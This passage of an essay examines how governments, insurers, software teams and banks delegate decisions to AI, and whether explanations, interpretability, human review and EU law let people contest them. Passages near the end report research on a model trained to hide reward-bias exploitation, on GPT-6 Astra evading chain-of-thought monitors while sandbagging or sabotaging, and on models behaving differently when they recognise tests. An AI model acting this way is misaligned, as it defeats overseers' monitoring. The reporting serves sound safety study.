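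Records that EFF obtained show that two contractors refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. One answer took 83 days, although CMS expects answers within three. Doctors described patients crying in pain while they waited. These complaints came from people who chose to respond to a survey about one contractor, so they don't show how common such delays were. A high refusal rate doesn't prove error either, since CMS chose these procedures because it suspected overuse. Independent clinicians could find out how often the refusals were wrong by re-examining a random sample of them.

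Little is publicly known about the AI. The contractors' tools are proprietary, so doctors can't find out how they work, even if the models are simple enough to understand. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the tools' accuracy and bias. EFF's account of the first thousand pages of records includes no test results, but CMS is still releasing documents.

CMS noticed problems quickly. Between January and March it wrote to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of refusals, according to Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. The letters became public only in October, because of the lawsuit. Congress has had less success in steering the programme. According to Fu (2026), in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found in May that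 CMS should have submitted WISeR to lawmakers before starting it. Senate Democrats then tried to end the programme and lost on a party-line vote.

That vote failed because most senators opposed it, and the technology would not have stopped them from ending WISeR. Medicare's older contractors still process the claims, and before 2026 they did so without asking most doctors to seek approval. Ending WISeR could become harder if the programme grows. A CMS planning document from 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. In November 2026 the agency also published a broader roadmap for AI in medicine, but National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* describes it as aspirational and non-binding.

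### Software that limits the reasons officials can give

Officials can lose discretion to a program even if it never recommends anything. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes eCAT, a program that examiners at the US Social Security Administration must use when they first decide a disability claim. The law sets out five steps for these decisions, which include checking whether the claimant is working and how severe her condition is. eCAT takes the examiner through the steps on a series of screens with required fields, then produces a standard document explaining the decision. Judges who later hear the case rely partly on that document.

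The examiner still decides, so eCAT would come below the lowest of the four degrees of delegation. But its designers choose which options she sees and the order in which she considers the evidence. Suppose the law allows her to consider a claimant's mild conditions in combination, but the screens cover each condition separately and have no field for the combination. She may leave that argument out of the file, and a judge who reads it then can't tell whether she rejected the argument, overlooked it or had nowhere to put it.

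Talbert's evidence that this happens in eCAT is limited. His main example is an update that stopped examiners from "inadvertently" basing a decision on one rule, and this may simply have prevented a legal mistake. Claimants can also appeal to an administrative law judge, who considers the claim afresh. But the agency changed how examiners across the country applied a legal standard by reconfiguring software, without amending the regulation.

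Talbert's second example, which is clearer, is the risk assessment tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses when deciding whether to detain people. The agency removed the tool's option to recommend release, and one study estimated that this halved the number of releases. Anyone could have understood the change if the agency had announced it. Talbert argues that agencies should consult the public before making such changes when officials have to use the software, when it restricts lawful lines of reasoning, and when its output becomes part of the record that courts review.

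An AI system that drafts officials' reasons could have a similar effect without a fixed set of screens. A caseworker at a benefits agency who writes her own refusal has to find a reason for it. If a language model drafts the refusal, she may accept the draft because it sounds right, and the tribunal would then read the model's reasons under her name. With eCAT, an investigator could look through the screens for a missing option. A language model has no list of options to check, so the investigator would have to compare thousands of drafts to find out which arguments it rarely used.

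### What governments disclose

Talbert's proposal assumes that the public knows which systems agencies use. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees the country's freedom of information law, tested this in October 2025. Its staff ran a few simple searches on the websites of 23 federal agencies legally allowed to automate decisions, to see what an ordinary member of the public could find.

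OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, published in January 2026, found that only four agencies disclosed that they used automated decisions. Nine others mentioned the subject without confirming that they automated anything, and ten did not mention it. None of the four explained clearly how they used automation, although the tax office gave a readable example and the main welfare agency had a page on the subject. No agency had published a policy on when it would automate a decision.

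OAIC did not ask the 19 agencies directly whether they automated decisions, and an agency with permission to do so may not use it, so these figures don't show that the agencies were hiding something. Outside sources suggested that two of the 19 probably used automation, but OAIC couldn't tell whether the other 17 did. A claimant would be unlikely to learn more from public sources than a regulator whose staff know the law.

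One agency stated publicly that it did not use AI in its decisions without human oversight, but OAIC found that it used a program to calculate fees. The statement may have been true, since a fee calculator need not involve AI, but readers could easily have concluded that nothing was automated. Robodebt used only simple arithmetic, so it would not have appeared in a register of AI either. OAIC therefore wants agencies to disclose every kind of automated decision, including those made by simple calculators. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy policies must also include information about automated decisions, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

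The United States and the United Kingdom keep central registers, mainly of AI and algorithmic tools. The US inventory for 2024 lists more than 1,700 uses of AI in federal agencies, over twice as many as the year before, but it leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It counts a tool that transcribes meetings and a model that helps decide who gets a benefit as one use each. Agencies have to mark the uses with serious consequences for people, and these are a better guide to delegation than the total.

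British departments have published records on fewer systems than the US inventory covers, but a good British record gives more detail about each one. The standard form covers what a tool does, how it fits into a decision, what staff do with its output and how people can appeal, which is close to what a claimant or her lawyer would need. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after the government had made them compulsory for its departments. Neither the US inventory nor the British records can show how much each government has delegated overall, because agencies describe their own systems and outsiders can't easily see what they have omitted.

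### Code that nobody on the team wrote

Software companies have better figures, because their tools log every change to a program. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. "When AI builds itself" (Anthropic, June 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Both companies sell AI coding tools, and they may not count AI-written code in the same way. The figures also don't measure how many decisions engineers delegate, since an engineer who asks for "a better login page" leaves much more of the design to the AI than one who specifies exactly what she wants and checks the result.

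A July 2026 study by He and colleagues examined 802 developers whose output had doubled. Teams accepted about the same share of these developers' changes into the shared program as before (the merge rate) and later undid about the same share (the revert rate). If AI were filling these programs with obviously bad code, teams would probably accept a smaller share of the changes or undo a larger one.

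Flat revert rates can't show that anyone still understands the programs. If output doubles and reviewers have no more time than before, they spend half as long on each change. They may then notice a smaller share of the faults, so the revert rate could stay flat while the code gets worse, as with the benefits agency's reported error rate. Developers can also fix a fault with a further change, which doesn't count as a revert.

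Such figures don't measure what Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, calls "cognitive debt." This is the growing gap between how a system is built and what its team collectively understands about how it works, why it works that way and how to change it. The older term "technical debt" refers to shortcuts in the code that someone will have to fix later, but cognitive debt can build up even if the code is excellent. It also differs from Zittrain's intellectual debt, because an explanation may exist in the code or in a former colleague's memory even though the present team doesn't have it.

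Storey reports that programmers describe getting lost in their own projects and losing the confidence to add features. Reviews take more effort, and new colleagues need longer to learn the system. Some engineers reply that this is just bad engineering, and that clear specifications, tests and careful review would prevent it. She largely agrees, but points out that AI has made new code faster to produce but no faster to understand, so a team under pressure will tend to put off understanding it. Some teams respond by writing tests that record what the code is for, or by keeping their design documents up to date. Storey thinks AI could help with this too. Her evidence is what programmers have told her or written, and she does not measure how common the problem is.

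An engineer can read any line of code that Claude wrote, so the code is not opaque in the way a neural network is. If the team still no longer understands the program, the cause is that it receives more code than it has time to read. Better interpretability would not help. A benefits agency that replaced its neural network with AI-written rules could have the same problem. Caseworkers could look up any rule but might not know why it was there or what would happen if they deleted it.

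Software teams also have advantages that agencies lack. They can run a new version alongside the old one, return to last week's version in minutes, and learn within hours that a payment page has stopped working. An agency can't undo a month of wrongful refusals so easily, and may not hear about them for years. If software teams are losing track of their systems even under these conditions, agencies will probably find it harder to keep track of theirs.

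### Banks and trading firms

The best evidence on finance comes from a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Three-quarters of the firms that replied were already using AI. Of the uses they reported, 55 per cent involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous.

Only 34 per cent of the firms said they completely understood the AI they used, and 46 per cent said they understood it partly, mainly because other companies had built the models. The models are opaque to these firms because of suppliers' secrecy and the firms' own lack of expertise, as well as the models' complexity. A bank that buys a model to help decide who gets a loan may not know what data the supplier trained it on, and then can't properly explain a refusal to the customer.

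These answers are self-reported and two years old, and AI agents have improved a lot since. They also count uses, so a chatbot for staff counts as much as a system that approves thousands of loans. In trading, a single use could matter more than all the others together. In 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market crises are profitable and act in ways that make crises more likely. The committee presented this as a scenario and did not claim to have seen it happen.

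### What the records leave out

Registers and surveys count AI systems, but judging whether people could regain control also requires knowing how much authority each system has and who could do its work if someone switched it off. Hardly any government or firm publishes this information, so the last column of this table is mostly inference.

| Case | What people delegate | Status in late 2026 | Who could take over |
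|---|---|---|---|
| UAE agents | Decisions, and some design of policy | Plan, with a first list of services approved | Existing staff, if the government keeps them |
| Albania's Diella | Choice of contractors, as promised | Assistant on a website before the announcement | Procurement officials |
| US draft regulations | Advice on the design of policy | In early use | Department lawyers |
| WISeR | Advice on refusals, possibly some approvals | In force in six states | Medicare's older contractors |
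| eCAT | The structure of officials' reasons | Compulsory | Disability examiners |
| AI-written code | Writing, and some design | Widespread at Google and Anthropic | Engineers who still know the program |
| British finance | Mostly advice and partial automation | In use at most firms surveyed in 2024 | Depends on the firm |

Little of this resembles the world that Kulveit and colleagues fear. In publicly documented systems that are already in use, a person usually has to approve the important decisions, and the most ambitious transfers of authority have only been promised. But a system's formal role may be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose a benefits agency registers a model that "supports caseworkers, who make the final decision". In its first year the agency has 300 caseworkers, who overrule the model on 12 per cent of claims. Five years later it has 40, who overrule it on 0.5 per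 cent. The model may have become more accurate, or the caseworkers may have stopped checking. The register entry would be true in both years without any revision.

An agency could easily publish more figures. It already knows how many staff it has, and its computers probably record how long each caseworker spends on a claim and how often they depart from the model's advice. It could also report how many employees can decide a claim unaided, when they last did so for a whole week, and what the contract allows if the agency wants to leave. These figures would give governments an equivalent to the measure Kulveit and colleagues suggest for corporate decisions. CMS had counts of refusals and delays for WISeR within weeks of its launch, but they became public only because of a lawsuit.

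## Tests of explanation, inspection and human review

A caseworker with the final say over a disability claim can correct the model's errors only if she can recognize them. The usual proposal for helping her is to have the model produce an explanation of its output. Researchers have tested this for years, mostly on tasks with lower stakes.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw how it multiplied a few features, such as floor area and the number of bathrooms, by fixed amounts and added up the results.

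In an experiment on pricing apartments, people who saw the workings of a model with only two features were better at guessing its predictions than people who didn't, but they followed those predictions no more closely. Seeing the workings also made people worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, such as badly overpricing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers overloaded people, so they paid less attention to how odd the apartment was.

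Language models explain themselves in fluent sentences, which are easier to read than coefficients and more persuasive. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

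Some explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, people worked out which exit a maze led to, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard and the AI drew its proposed route, people accepted fewer wrong answers, because following a line is much easier than solving a maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people use an explanation to check an answer if checking takes less effort than working the answer out.

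This probably explains why sources helped in Kim's experiment, and it suggests testing refusal letters by whether the claimant can check the reasons given. She can compare "Your file records savings of £18,000" with her bank statement in a minute. "The evidence as a whole does not indicate serious difficulty walking" may sound more considerate, but it gives her nothing to check and so does little to help her contest the decision.

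### Do a model's stated reasons match what drove its answer?

A model's explanation can be easy to check and still not describe how the model reached its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model instead described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, because it had learned to explain addition from people's explanations.

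Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, tested whether these steps mention what changed a model's answer. They gave models the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. In those cases Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent, though both models are old by 2026 standards.

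A more recent experiment more closely resembles an agency using AI to write its letters. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no obviously correct answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. When the model had a clear preference, they began its reply with the opposite choice and let it continue. In 88 per cent of cases, it went on to argue for that choice.

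When an agency uses one model to score claims and another to draft the letters, the drafting model receives a refusal and writes reasons for it without access to what produced the score. A claimant who rebuts those reasons may be rebutting something that played no part in the decision.

False reasons can still be of some use to her. If the law holds an agency to the reasons it gave, a tribunal that rejects them can overturn the refusal. But the agency can then refuse her again and produce new reasons in seconds.

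### What interpretability could read in 2026

Interpretability research doesn't rely on the model's own account. Gurnee and colleagues developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates a language model's internal state into words. At each layer the model holds a long list of numbers, h. The researchers measured how a small change in that list would alter the list at the final layer, from which the model picks its next word, and averaged the result over a thousand sample texts:

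J = E[∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)]

Multiplying the current list by J, then converting the result to words as the model does at its last layer, ranks the words that the model is disposed, on average, to output, though it may never output them.

In one example, a user mentions having taken Tylenol and adds that the pain has gone. The top words at that point include "safe" if the dose is 1,000 milligrams, but include "dangerous" and "WARNING" if it is 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous overdose. The model therefore represents the danger before the user has finished asking a question.

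The lens can also reveal goals that a model doesn't mention. The researchers applied it to a model that others had trained to exploit supposed biases in its own training process and to hide this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of the lens's output even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23, but never did so for an ordinary model. An older version of the technique found neither word.

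This is good evidence that auditors can sometimes find what a model conceals, but in this test they already knew what was hidden and which words to count. An auditor examining the internals of an agency's model would have to decide whether "fraud" near the top of a list of 25 words showed prejudice or a reasonable response to a forged payslip. Gurnee and colleagues call their lens imperfect and incomplete. It finds only concepts that correspond to single items in the model's vocabulary, its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and it misses most of what the model represents.

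The technique also needs a model that produces words, because a neural network that only scores claims has no vocabulary to translate its numbers into. Researchers have other methods for such networks, but the impressive recent results are for language models.

While this kind of inspection was improving, an easier kind, reading a model's chain of thought, was getting worse. Companies monitor their models partly in this way, which can reveal a plan to break a rule before the model carries it out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. In some tests it escaped detection when it deliberately performed badly, and it sometimes got past the company's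 monitors while carrying out sabotage.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The findings show what the model can do when told to, but give little indication of how often it would do so in a benefits office. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

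The cause may be partly architectural. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says Astra uses "looped Transformers", networks that pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The experts Fortune quotes worried less about Astra than about its successors, because other companies might copy the design and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that OpenAI researchers had helped write a 2025 paper that called readable reasoning valuable but "fragile".

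So far, inspection is mainly useful for understanding models, and mostly to a few specialists with access to the weights. A claimant can't apply the Jacobian lens to the model that refused her claim. If she could, the list of words it produces might help her lawyer decide where to look, but I doubt a tribunal would accept it as proof.

### Why reading one model would not explain an agency

Suppose interpretability succeeded completely, so that an engineer could state exactly why any model produced any output. The benefits agency uses four models. One summarises medical letters, one scores claims, one sends suspicious claims to the fraud team and one drafts decisions.

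A doctor writes that a claimant "can walk 200 metres on a good day but rarely leaves the house". A summarising model shortens this to "can walk 200 metres", and a scoring model then gives the claimant a low score, which is reasonable for someone who can walk that far. An engineer who read the scoring model would find nothing wrong with it. A different engineer who read the summarising model might not object either, because a summary has to leave something out and she doesn't know how much weight the scoring model gives to walking distance.

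Small error rates also add up. If each of the four models treats 97 per cent of eligible claimants correctly, and their errors are independent, only about 89 per cent of eligible claimants are treated correctly by all four. Each vendor can truthfully report an error rate of 3 per cent while at least one model treats about 11 per cent of eligible claimants incorrectly. An update to one model can also change how the others behave, even if nobody has modified them.

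What happens to a claim also depends on the fraud team's targets, the threshold the minister chose and the vendor's contract, none of which is in any model's weights. To understand the agency, someone has to study the whole process. One inexpensive way to start is to send invented claims through it from beginning to end, as consumer groups send test shoppers into stores. These tests would reveal the effect of the shortened letter even if all four models stayed opaque. People could learn all this and still lack the power to change it, as shown in the earlier discussion of leverage.

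### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that institutions should avoid opaque models for such decisions because any explanation of one must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it. If an explanation agrees 90 per cent of the time, it misdescribes one decision in ten, and a claimant can't tell whether hers is among them.

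She also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. For data that fits into a table, such as age, income and past convictions, she finds that careful work usually produces a simple model about as accurate as a complicated one. Her best-known example is a rival to the sentencing tool COMPAS. It predicts that a defendant will be arrested again only if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. These three rules are the whole model, which is about as accurate as COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) got a similar result with a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions. It was right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 65 per cent for COMPAS.

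In one medical study, being able to read the model may have mattered more than its accuracy. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, predicted which pneumonia patients would die. They measured how often each model ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. A readable model scored 0.86, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read, scored 0.85. The readable model had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk, because hospitals had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they survived more often. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home could have killed some of these patients. Doctors could see the rule in the readable model and remove it.

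Interpretable models lose more accuracy on images. Rudin and colleagues built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs, and it can show which parts it compared. *This Looks Like That* (2019) reports that the network was up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks. It is also only partly readable, because a neural network still determines what counts as similar. For open-ended language, nobody has a model that can draft a decision letter and is also simple enough to read.

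This limits how far the benefits agency could follow Rudin's advice. It could use a short list of rules to decide claims, but someone first has to turn a doctor's letter into entries in a table. If a language model does that, the opacity moves to an earlier step, where fewer people will think to look for it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments are also a problem for Rudin, because seeing the workings of the kind of model she recommends made people worse at correcting its mistakes.

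The apartment hunters were working alone and quickly, though, and a readable rule is more useful to people who have time and a reason to study it. One court case against a bad rule can help everyone the rule affects, as with Robodebt's averaging, and a legislator can change that rule without changing the others. Readable rules are the only technical remedy with a good claim to serve understanding, contesting and steering together. For decisions that rest on tabular data, I see little excuse for not at least building the simple model and measuring how much accuracy, if any, it would lose.

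### European rights to an explanation

European law gives people some help with contesting automated decisions, but Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only fully automated ones, so a company might avoid it by leaving the last step to someone else. When a woman who had been refused a loan asked for information about her credit score, the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that its customers made the decisions.

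The Court of Justice of the European Union, or CJEU (2023), disagreed, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application if the score was low. On SCHUFA's reading, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the woman, because it had made no decision, and the bank could not have explained it, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

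The case was about two companies, but a claimant could use the same reasoning against an agency whose caseworkers almost never depart from a model's score. That argument would be harder to make if the caseworkers often disagreed with the model, so how often they overrule it would be evidence about which rights the claimant has.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit company, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it disclosed suggested that her credit was good.

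The CJEU held that she had a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result in her case. It reasoned that people can't exercise their right to contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The company has to describe, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step. A company can't use its system's complexity as an excuse. If it claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the secret to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), adds that a country may not make a general rule that trade secrets override the right.

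This deals well with secrecy and lack of expertise, but it is less clear how anyone can comply when a model is too complex for its own engineers to understand. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed her result. An agency can do this even for an opaque model but, as Freiesleben and colleagues argue, this information doesn't show whether the refusal was wrong. An agency that takes "actually applied" seriously may find that using a readable model is the safest way to obey the law.

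Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used to decide on benefits, jobs and credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system, and must stay aware of automation bias. Article 86 lets someone harmed by a decision ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions in which a person took a real part.

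Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, changed part of the timetable. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, it postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which cover the classification of high-risk systems and the duties attached to them. Article 14 is in the second section.

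| Provision | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, for uses such as benefits, jobs and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Apparently unchanged |

The right to an explanation in Article 86 seems to be in force already, because the article is in Chapter IX and the Omnibus changes only the dates of obligations that it specifically addresses, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An organisation could argue that it has no high-risk systems to explain until then. I don't know of any court that has ruled on this. The GDPR could also change. The European Commission has proposed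 amendments that were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

These rights all depend on a person knowing that a system harmed her and being willing to pursue a case. The Austrian customer's case against Dun & Bradstreet concerned a €10 phone contract. She won in 2019 but was still trying to get her explanation in 2025.

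### Can human review make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, compared what 41 human oversight policies expected of people with what experiments show people can do. He concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies require. They follow bad advice and overrule good advice, and explanations or warnings don't reliably help them tell the two apart. Green therefore disputes the assumption behind Article 14, that people can oversee AI systems if the design allows it.

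His second, more troubling argument is that these policies can make matters worse, because a promise of human review makes a flawed system acceptable to courts and the public. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS partly because they remained free to disagree with it. When a system fails, the promise also shifts blame toward the caseworker who didn't catch the mistake and away from the minister who bought the system and the company that built it.

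Human review can be cursory. In 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had signed off more than 300,000 refusals in two months after a program flagged the claims. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Anyone who asked whether a doctor had reviewed the claim would still have been told that one had. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment and did not prevent treatment, since the refusals came afterwards.

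The best evidence against Green's first argument comes from the child welfare office in Allegheny County, whose scoring tool is simple enough for auditors to read. For a time, a technical fault gave staff wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault and overruling the tool could require a supervisor's approval.

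These staff had information beyond the score, which participants in experiments often lack. They had heard what the caller said about the child and could look up the family's history. A Cigna doctor with 1.2 seconds per case has no time to use such information. This suggests that human review works better when reviewers have information the model lacks and time to think about it. The evidence comes from only one office, though, and the staff still followed some wrong scores.

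Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) give a different reply in *Humans in the Loop*. They point out that lawmakers give human reviewers other jobs besides catching errors. A reviewer may be there to take responsibility, slow a system down, or treat the person affected with some dignity, and an arrangement that works well for one of these jobs can work badly for another. They want laws to specify the reviewer's job and give her what she needs to do it.

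I find this convincing for appeals. A reviewer who is told that the income on a claimant's file belongs to someone else doesn't have to find the error herself. She only has to check the payslips and have the power to pay. This kind of review helps people contest decisions quite well. Routine approval of thousands of outputs, which is what oversight means in many policies, supports none of the three capacities unless someone tests whether the reviewers catch errors, for instance by planting some.

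Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show with evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review this case before the agency went ahead. That would serve steering, because people could reject a system before anyone depended on it. But Green's remedy should also be backed by evidence, and I know of no study that compares agencies that follow this procedure with agencies that don't. An agency that can write a reassuring policy on human oversight could presumably do the same with the justification.

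### AI that explains institutions

AI could also help people understand institutions that were hard to follow long before anyone automated them. Santa Clara County in California holds more than 24 million property deed documents, some of which contain old clauses that barred people of particular races from buying a home. These clauses have been unenforceable since 1948, and in 2021 California told its counties to find and strike them out. Faiz Surani, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to look for them, and estimate in *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* that it saved 86,500 hours of work. The results also showed, in more detail than anyone had known before, that the clauses covered about one in four of the county's properties by 1950 and that a small number of developers were responsible for a disproportionate share.

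The county became easier to understand even though the model that searched its deeds is opaque. The clauses were hard to find but easy to confirm. A lawyer could read each clause the model found, and people could check a sample of the deeds in which it had found nothing.

New York City's chatbot for business owners told them what the law was. In 2024 Colin Lecher reported for The Markup that it had said landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, which is illegal in the city, and that employers could take a share of workers' tips. A landlord who already knew the law would have spotted the mistake, but wouldn't have needed to ask. Models have improved a great deal since then and make fewer mistakes of this kind, so their answers are more useful and people have less reason to check them.

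The worry that people would only be swapping one opaque system for another seems right about some uses and wrong about others. When a tool cites paragraph 14 of a regulation, the user can check the answer by reading that paragraph. But if the answer is that a 900-page bill is good for disabled people overall, she has to trust it or read the whole bill. People are likely to want more help with bigger questions, and they are also less able to check the answers to those questions.

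She could ask a second model from a different company, but this is a limited check because models tend to make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Agreement between two models about a bill is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two lawyers who have read it separately, though the models cost much less.

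It also matters who runs the AI interpreter. A benefits agency's assistant might explain the rules accurately but never mention that most people who appeal win. A charity's assistant could tell claimants this. It could also collect refusals from thousands of people and detect that claimants with chronic fatigue do unusually badly, which no single caseworker or claimant could see. AI would then help people contest and steer an institution whose models they still couldn't understand.

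### Are algorithms easier to audit than officials?

Some economists and lawyers think delegation could make institutions easier to hold to account. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that human discrimination is hard to prove because people can hide their motives or be unaware of them. An algorithm has a stated objective, training data and a program that anyone with access can run again. They add that the law has to require institutions to keep all three and hand them over.

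The strongest example involves a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues (*Science*, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The program used predicted cost as a proxy for illness, and American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen from 18 to 47 per cent. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which removed most of the bias.

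They did this using the program's scores, the patients' records and knowledge of what it had been built to predict, without interpreting its internal workings. An agency that discovers the same bias in 300 caseworkers has to retrain or replace them all, and may never be sure that this worked.

People can also audit officials without knowing how they reasoned. *Refugee Roulette* (2007) compared American immigration judges and found that one judge in Miami had granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent. But the comparison required years of decisions, and it could not show which applicants were refused asylum only because of the judge they got. Rerunning a model with one fact changed is quicker and shows whether that fact alters the decision for a given applicant.

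This advantage depends first on access. Obermeyer's team had a hospital's data, but doctors in Medicare's WISeR programme can't find out how the tools used by the programme's contractors work. An algorithm that only its vendor may test is harder to audit than a caseworker, who can at least be called as a witness.

The advantage may also be smaller for advanced language models, because auditing by experiment assumes that a system treats a test like a real case. That assumption is safe for a credit formula, which can't behave better because a regulator is watching. But Gurnee and colleagues found that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in a model's internal state during safety tests, and that suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested could make it misbehave in ways it otherwise hadn't. Auditors of language models would do better to rely less on invented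 claims and re-examine a random sample of real ones that the agency has already decided.
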